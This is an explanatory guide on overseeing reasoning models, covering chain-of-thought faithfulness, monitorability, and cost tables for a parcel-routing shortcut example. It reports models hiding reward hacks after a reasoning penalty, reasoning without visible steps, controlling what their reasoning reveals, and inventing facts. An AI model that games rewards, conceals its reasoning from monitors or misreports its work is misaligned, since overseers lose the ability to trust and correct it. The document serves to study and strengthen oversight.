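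An overseer can check a stated reason with a counterfactual test. If a model writes that it rejected a supplier because of a large order backlog, the overseer can shrink the backlog in the prompt and rerun it several times. If the model still rejects the supplier as often as before but cites something else, the backlog was not the reason.

### A penalty that fell on the wording

Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's post on the safety of its new model, describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, in this case reward hacks, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and not part of any production model.

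Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the model to mention hacking less.

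If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of hacks, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it didn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Silent hacks quadrupled. An overseer who only counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

A made-up reward shows how this can happen. Suppose a hack or an honest success earns 1 point, mentioning the hack loses 0.5, and honest work succeeds 60% of the time. On average, an open hack then earns 0.5, honest work 0.6 and a silent hack 1. The penalty makes honest work better than an open hack, but a silent hack is still best. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

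### Harder problems with no visible reasoning

A chain of thought is most useful to an overseer when the model can't solve the problem without it, because the model then has to write down at least some of the work. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing any. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this with mathematics problems. Without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

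This matters for monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), states that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

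One cause seems to be general progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, links reasoning without written steps to perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the actual tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, its perplexity is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

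A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity before further training improved models' reasoning without written steps, as did some changes to their architecture. Since developers already try to lower perplexity, they may unintentionally weaken oversight that relies on reading the written steps. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the blogger draganover (2026) also reports a strong correlation and asks all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

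Models are also gaining control over what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found little control in leading models. By December, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at following instructions about what to leave out, though they still had trouble when the reasoning was very long. Those tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave things out unprompted.

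Wang and colleagues at OpenAI call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and an honest account is useful even if the model didn't need it. But the overseer can no longer assume that the reasoning is written down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, had already called monitoring written reasoning promising but possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, an article on researchers' concerns that GPT-6 Astra reasons less in visible text, Constantin (2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper.

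An overseer can check how much a task depends on writing by having the model do it with and without a chain of thought. If accuracy is 90% with one and 30% without, at least two thirds of the right answers depended on having room to write. If it is 90% and 88%, nearly all the right answers could have come from work the overseer never sees.

### What brevity costs the overseer

Written reasoning can help people check a model's answer. The standard of net value leaves out this benefit when it rates a model as better for getting the same answers with fewer tokens. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two Indian films came out later, when it didn't know one of the dates. The model made up dates to suit the question. It admitted uncertainty in 32% of its chains of thought but never in its final answers, so a user who saw only the answers would have had no warning.

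Shorter reasoning doesn't always make oversight harder. In Arcuschin and colleagues' main experiment, the length of a chain of thought had almost no correlation with unfaithfulness (0.009). Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly less faithful with a budget of 64,000 tokens than with 1,024. On some questions, it declined to answer with the smaller budget because it lacked information, but invented reasons for a yes or no with the larger one. However, these results cover only one kind of inconsistency on short factual questions. They don't show whether a monitor can catch a mistake in a long task.

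Boppana and colleagues' results also suggest that some of the written reasoning can be cut with little loss. By stopping R1 once the probe was 95% confident, they saved 68% of its tokens on general-knowledge questions and kept 97% of its accuracy. Most of the missing text would have come after the answer was settled, so it could reveal little about how the model reached that answer, though it might still have contained facts that a reader could check.

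By contrast, Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a model that became less monitorable when its chains of thought were compressed. They then trained it further, rewarding chains that carry more information about the model's output, and monitorability improved. This suggests that what a chain contains matters more than its length, but it would resolve the conflict between brevity and monitorability only if the chains stayed short. The reward also doesn't guarantee that a chain faithfully describes how the model reached its output, because a derivation the model never used can in principle still predict the answer perfectly.

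The overseer can include this cost when choosing a budget. At each budget, a reader or monitor looks for errors in a set of answers whose correctness the overseer already knows. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Budget (tokens) | Accuracy | Wrong answers the reader catches | Answers that are wrong and get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 94% | 20% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 60% | 2.0% |
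| 8,000 | 95% | 65% | 1.75% |

Judged by accuracy alone, 200 tokens are almost as good as 1,000. But suppose an error that gets through costs $10 and 1,000 tokens cost 1 cent. Leaving aside false alarms and the reader's time, going from 200 to 1,000 tokens costs 0.8 cents per answer and prevents 28 cents of harm. Going from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens costs another 7 cents and prevents 2.5 cents of harm.

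## Deciding whether to accept, restrict or train away a shortcut

Suppose a delivery company uses a model to decide which parcels can go by air. As a shortcut, the model judges each parcel by the product's title and skips the rest of the description. On ordinary parcels, the shortcut is right 95% of the time and takes 200 tokens, while reasoning through the whole description is right 97% of the time and takes 4,000. These figures are invented, but an overseer with real measurements could work through the same steps.

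### What an error has to cost

At $10 per million tokens, the extra 3,800 tokens cost 3.8 cents. They raise accuracy by two percentage points, so they pay for themselves if an error costs more than

$$\frac{\$0.038}{0.97 - 0.95} = \$1.90$$

If an ordinary error costs $1 because a parcel that could have gone by air goes by road, full reasoning costs 3.8 cents per parcel to prevent 2 cents of harm. The shortcut is therefore better by 1.8 cents.

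Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, give a more general version of this calculation. The expected cost of a query is

$$C + \lambda_L L + \lambda_E\,P(\text{error}) + \lambda_A\,P(\text{no answer})$$

where $C$ is the price of the computation, $L$ is the waiting time, and the $\lambda$ terms are the prices of waiting, of an error and of getting no answer. Waiting can cost more than the tokens. If the model writes 100 tokens per second, full reasoning takes 38 seconds longer. At $1 per minute, that adds 63 cents, and an error would have to cost about $34 before full reasoning was worthwhile.

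They compared three reasoning models with three ordinary ones on 500 of the hardest MATH questions. The reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question but, ignoring waiting time, were the better choice once an error cost more than 20 cents. (The paper's abstract gives this figure as one cent.) Results for newer models are similar. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), the best models scored 82.5% at under 25 cents per task, and a cheap one scored 78% at 3 cents. The better models are therefore worth their price if an error costs more than about $4.90, though the threshold may be lower.

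The price of an error is usually the hardest number to find. For a medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson start from a malpractice payout of about $500,000 and estimate that one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, which gives $333 per error. This figure covers only damages and leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, so an overseer who cares about patients needs a much higher one.

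They conclude that companies should typically use the most powerful model available, because errors cost more than computation. This is good advice where longer reasoning is more accurate, but if accuracy falls as the reasoning budget grows, the extra tokens are not worth paying for, however much errors cost.

### A rare group that the average hides

Now add a rare group to the example. In 1% of parcels there is a lithium battery that only the full description mentions. The shortcut is right about 20% of these parcels and full reasoning about 90%, and each error brings a $500 fine. Spread over all parcels, the shortcut's extra fines come to

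$$0.01 \times (0.90 - 0.20) \times \$500 = \$3.50$$

per parcel. This is almost 200 times what the shortcut saves on an ordinary parcel, but average accuracy barely registers it. With the battery parcels included, the shortcut scores 94.3% and full reasoning 96.9%, so the gap between them grows from 2 points to 2.7.

A larger random test is an inefficient way to find such a group. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. The shortcut saves 1.8 cents per parcel, so to justify it the company would have to show that it causes avoidable $500 errors on fewer than 0.0036% of parcels. If a random test of $n$ parcels finds no such error, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/n$, so the test would need about 83,000 parcels.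 Testing just 50 battery parcels would reveal the problem by producing about 40 errors.

Jones and colleagues also offer a way to use a small test to forecast the risk across many more queries. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if that query usually doesn't, and extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk in 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The method assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source, so it won't help with a kind of parcel the company has never carried.

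### Changing inputs and people who exploit the rule

The extra fines rise in proportion to the share of battery parcels. At 5% they come to $17.50 per parcel, and a single new customer selling electric toothbrushes could raise the share that far. The model would be no worse than before, so repeating the original test on the original parcels would show no change.

Sellers may also learn that the shortcut relies on the title. If parcels with batteries cost more to send, some sellers will leave the word "battery" out of their titles. The historical share of 1% is then a poor guide to the company's future losses. For a seller who sends only disguised battery parcels, expected fines are $400 per parcel with the shortcut and $50 with full reasoning.

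Full reasoning can also fail against repeated attempts. Suppose a seller keeps rewording and resubmitting a rejected description, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$, so the company would also need to limit resubmissions.

### Routing, examples and checks

The company can choose among several remedies or combine them. Suppose that a separate check costs half a cent per parcel, catches 90% of battery errors and wrongly flags 2% of the other parcels, and that a member of staff settles each flag for $1. These are the expected costs per parcel:

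| Option | Tokens, checks and staff | Ordinary errors | Battery errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut for every parcel | under $0.01 | $0.05 | $4.00 | $4.05 |
| Full reasoning for every parcel | $0.04 | $0.03 | $0.50 | $0.57 |
| Full reasoning for battery parcels only, with a perfect router | under $0.01 | $0.05 | $0.50 | $0.55 |
| The same, with a router that misses 10% of them | under $0.01 | $0.05 | $0.85 | $0.90 |
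| Shortcut plus a separate check | $0.03 | $0.05 | $0.40 | $0.48 |
| Full reasoning plus a separate check | $0.07 | $0.03 | $0.05 | $0.15 |

Accepting the shortcut makes sense only if the company carries no hidden batteries, and it then has to keep checking for them. It could run full reasoning on 500 random parcels a day, for about $20. If 1% of parcels contained hidden batteries, this would find about 63 in two weeks, so finding even a few would be a warning.

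Routing sends risky inputs to longer reasoning and leaves the rest to the shortcut. It is attractive when failures are easy to recognise or fairly minor. Here, a router saves 1.8 cents on each ordinary parcel, but every battery parcel it misses adds $350 in expected fines. If it misses more than about one in 200 battery parcels, using longer reasoning for every parcel would cost the company less. If the fine were $5 instead of $500, even the router that misses 10% would be cheaper than using either the shortcut or longer reasoning for every parcel.

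Many routers rely on the model's own confidence. A quick model answers first, and a question goes to a stronger model only if the first seems unsure. For such a cascade, Zellinger and Thomson give the error rate as

$$(1-d)\,e_{\text{quick}} + d\,e_{\text{strong}} + \mathrm{Cov}(D, E_{\text{strong}}) - \mathrm{Cov}(D, E_{\text{quick}})$$

where $d$ is the share of questions passed on, the $e$ terms are the two models' error rates, and the covariances measure how far passing a question on ($D$) coincides with each model's errors ($E$). If confidence has nothing to do with errors, the covariances are zero and the cascade does no better than passing on questions at random. A model that reads only the title may be just as confident about the disguised parcels as about the others.

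In their tests, again ignoring waiting time, using the strong model for everything usually beat a cascade once an error cost more than 10 cents. A cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B was the exception, and remained the better choice for errors costing up to $10,000. That model was less accurate than a smaller Llama model but better at recognising its own mistakes. It also graded all the answers, which may have slightly inflated its results.

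Some methods add a statistical guarantee. *PAC Reasoning* (2025) limits the accuracy lost by switching off a model's reasoning on some questions. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) uses the probabilities of an answer's tokens to decide whether to release the answer, while controlling the risk of releasing a wrong one. These guarantees generally require future inputs to resemble those used to set the threshold, which an adversary can prevent. They also apply only to the average, so a system that keeps errors below 5% could still get every battery parcel wrong.

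Adding students' records to the prompt corrected Claude Opus 4's grade predictions, and adding a dozen worked examples of descriptions with hidden batteries might similarly correct the model here. If the examples took 1,000 tokens, they would cost at most 1 cent per parcel at the assumed price. The overseer should then test the model on descriptions worded differently from the examples, in case it has only learned to look for a few new words.

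If the shortcut uses a cue that should make no difference, the overseer can cancel the cue's effect when the model answers. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) have a second model rewrite the input with each possible value of the cue, then average the first model's predictions. Suppose a model guesses people's occupations from short biographies, and gives a 70% chance that someone is a nurse when the text says "she" and 50% when it says "he". Averaging gives 60% whichever pronoun the original text used. In tests with six language models, this method often worked nearly as well as retraining on balanced data.

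The method requires the overseer to know the cue and be sure it is irrelevant. Matton and colleagues define shortcuts as correlations that may not hold in use, but some do hold. Study hours, for example, help predict grades, so averaging over them would discard useful information.

A separate check is useful because it doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. The cheapest option in the table combines such a check with full reasoning. But this result assumes that the check catches 90% of the errors that remain after full reasoning, which are probably the hardest to catch. It also assumes that the check makes different mistakes from the model. A check that read only the titles would miss the same parcels as the shortcut.

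### Training for shorter reasoning

A company with access to the model's weights can also retrain it. One kind of training addresses wasted reasoning by rewarding answers close to the length that correct answers need. Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, draw eight answers to each training problem and find the length $\ell^*$ of the shortest correct one. An answer of length $\ell$ then earns

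$$r = \alpha\,\mathbb{I}[\text{correct}] - \beta\,\lvert \ell - \ell^* \rvert$$

with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.001$ in one version. If the shortest correct answer has 1,000 tokens, it earns 2. A wrong answer of 900 tokens earns −0.1, and a correct answer of 3,200 tokens earns −0.2. The reward can therefore rank a long correct answer below a short wrong one.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model this way shortened its answers by about 62%. Its accuracy rose by an average of seven points on mathematics but fell from 68.3% to 63.1% on BBH, a varied set of hard reasoning tasks. The share of its reasoning spent on checking and correcting itself fell by 14 points. When Yi and colleagues set the target to the shortest answer, correct or not, and dropped the reward for correctness, training collapsed within 100 steps.

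Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) retested the model in *SmartThinker* and found that its average accuracy on mathematics had fallen from 73.1% to 68.3%. The tests differed, and the token limit is one likely reason for the conflicting results. The original tests stopped answers at 16,000 tokens, which may have cut off some of the untrained model's long answers, while the retest allowed 32,768.

SmartThinker estimates the length at which accuracy peaks. It assumes that the lengths of all answers to a question follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_1$ and variance $\sigma_1^2$, and that the lengths of correct answers follow a narrower one with mean $\mu_2$ and variance $\sigma_2^2$. Accuracy is then highest at

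$$\ell^{\text{opt}} = \mu_2 - \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{(\sigma_1/\sigma_2)^2 - 1}$$

If all answers average 5,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 2,000, and correct ones average 4,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000, the peak is at about 3,700. The method penalises only correct answers longer than this, and keeps the penalty small enough that training never discourages a correct answer. Across three models, answers became 36% to 48% shorter on average, and accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.4 points. But Hu and colleagues warn that compressing answers that are already short, or answers to hard questions, may make a model lose its ability to reason accurately.

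A simpler penalty can fail to keep answers short. When He and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount per token from the reward, Qwen3-4B's answers first got shorter, then longer again, mainly because its wrong answers grew. They got better results when they split 16 answers to each question into shorter and longer halves and rewarded shorter or longer answers depending on which half was more accurate. Qwen3-4B then averaged 57.4% on four mathematics tests, compared with 54.8% after training without a length term, and used 11% fewer tokens.

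Training a model to reason more briefly can also make it less predictable. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three models this way across 15 settings. In 11 of them, the written reasoning became a worse guide to how the model would answer related questions, mostly because its answers had become less consistent. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes with a simple rule, answering "yes" for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and "no" for 99% of the others. After one version of the training, it no longer applied the rule consistently. It answered "yes" in 91% of attempts for patients in the diabetic range, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for those with normal glucose, yet it still named glucose as the main factor in its reasoning.

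Monitors could usually still tell when a hint had influenced an answer, except after the heaviest compression. The share of cases in which Qwen3-8B's reasoning failed to mention a misleading hint the model had followed rose from 6% before training to 40% after the heaviest compression. An overseer who chooses shorter reasoning should therefore repeat the tests for consistency and hidden influences as well as accuracy.

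### Training against shortcuts

A second kind of training tries to stop a model from learning shortcuts at all. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, call their method shortcut-aware reasoning training, or SART. It uses gradients, which give the direction in which each training example pushes the model's weights. The method gives an example $s$ the score

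$$S(s) = \max(0,\; 0.3 - A(s)) + \max(0,\; R(s) - 0.5)$$

$A$ measures how well the example's gradient agrees with the gradient from a separate validation set, from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction). $R$ is the share of the gradient that comes from the final answer rather than the written reasoning. The example gets a weight of $e^{-3S}$. With $A = 0.1$ and $R = 0.8$, the score $S$ is 0.5 and the weight is about 0.22, so the example has less than a quarter of its normal influence.

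SART also redirects the updates from suspect examples by reducing the part that comes from the answer and removing the part that lies along the validation gradient. The second step is puzzling for examples that agree slightly with the validation set, such as those at $A = 0.2$, because the part it removes was pushing the model in a useful direction.

Cao and colleagues tested SART on a model with only 3.2 million parameters and three artificial tasks. In one, the model had to say whether two numbers add up to at least 10, but 70% of the training examples followed the rule "the first number is at least 5". On test questions where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, accuracy across the three tasks averaged 19.4% after ordinary training and 87.9% after SART. Training with SART took about 2.5 times as long. The improvement is large, but it doesn't show that SART would work on a full-sized language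 model.

It also doesn't show what happens to useful heuristics, because the experimenters chose shortcuts that conflict with the right answer. The first half of the score depends on the validation set. If that set consists of quizzes whose options all end in different digits, learning the last-digit rule is consistent with it and isn't penalized. The same rule looks like a defect when the set consists of multiplication problems without options.

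The second half penalises quick answers even when they are right. A training example containing only "36 + 59 = 95" has no written reasoning, so $R$ is 1 and the weight falls to 0.22 no matter how well the example agrees with the validation set. In effect, this requires written reasoning on every task and would probably discourage some efficient approximations along with the harmful fallacies.

An overseer could drop the second half and draw the validation set from the model's real work, so that the score measures failure at the task. The rare group would still need extra weight, because it would make up only 1% of the set. If the delivery company weighted each parcel by the cost of an error, the battery parcels would account for about 83% of the total. With any method, the training should target the answers and not penalise the model for mentioning a shortcut. Gemini 4 Argon's developers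 accidentally penalised such mentions.

### Evidence that would reverse the decision

The overseer should record the reason for a decision together with the results that would overturn it:

| Decision | Evidence that would overturn it |
|---|---|
| Accept the shortcut | A targeted test finds a costly group of failures, that group becomes more common, or somebody gains by sending such inputs |
| Use full reasoning for everything | Accuracy falls when the overseer assigns a larger budget, or the errors it prevents cost less than the tokens and the wait |
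| Route risky inputs | The router misses so many costly inputs that the losses exceed the savings |
| Supply worked examples | The errors return when new inputs use different wording |
| Require a separate check | The check misses the same errors that the model makes |
| Train for shorter reasoning | Accuracy falls on hard questions, repeated answers become less consistent, or the reasoning stops mentioning what influenced the answer |
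| Train against the shortcut | Accuracy falls on real inputs where the old rule worked, or a counterfactual test shows that the model still uses it |
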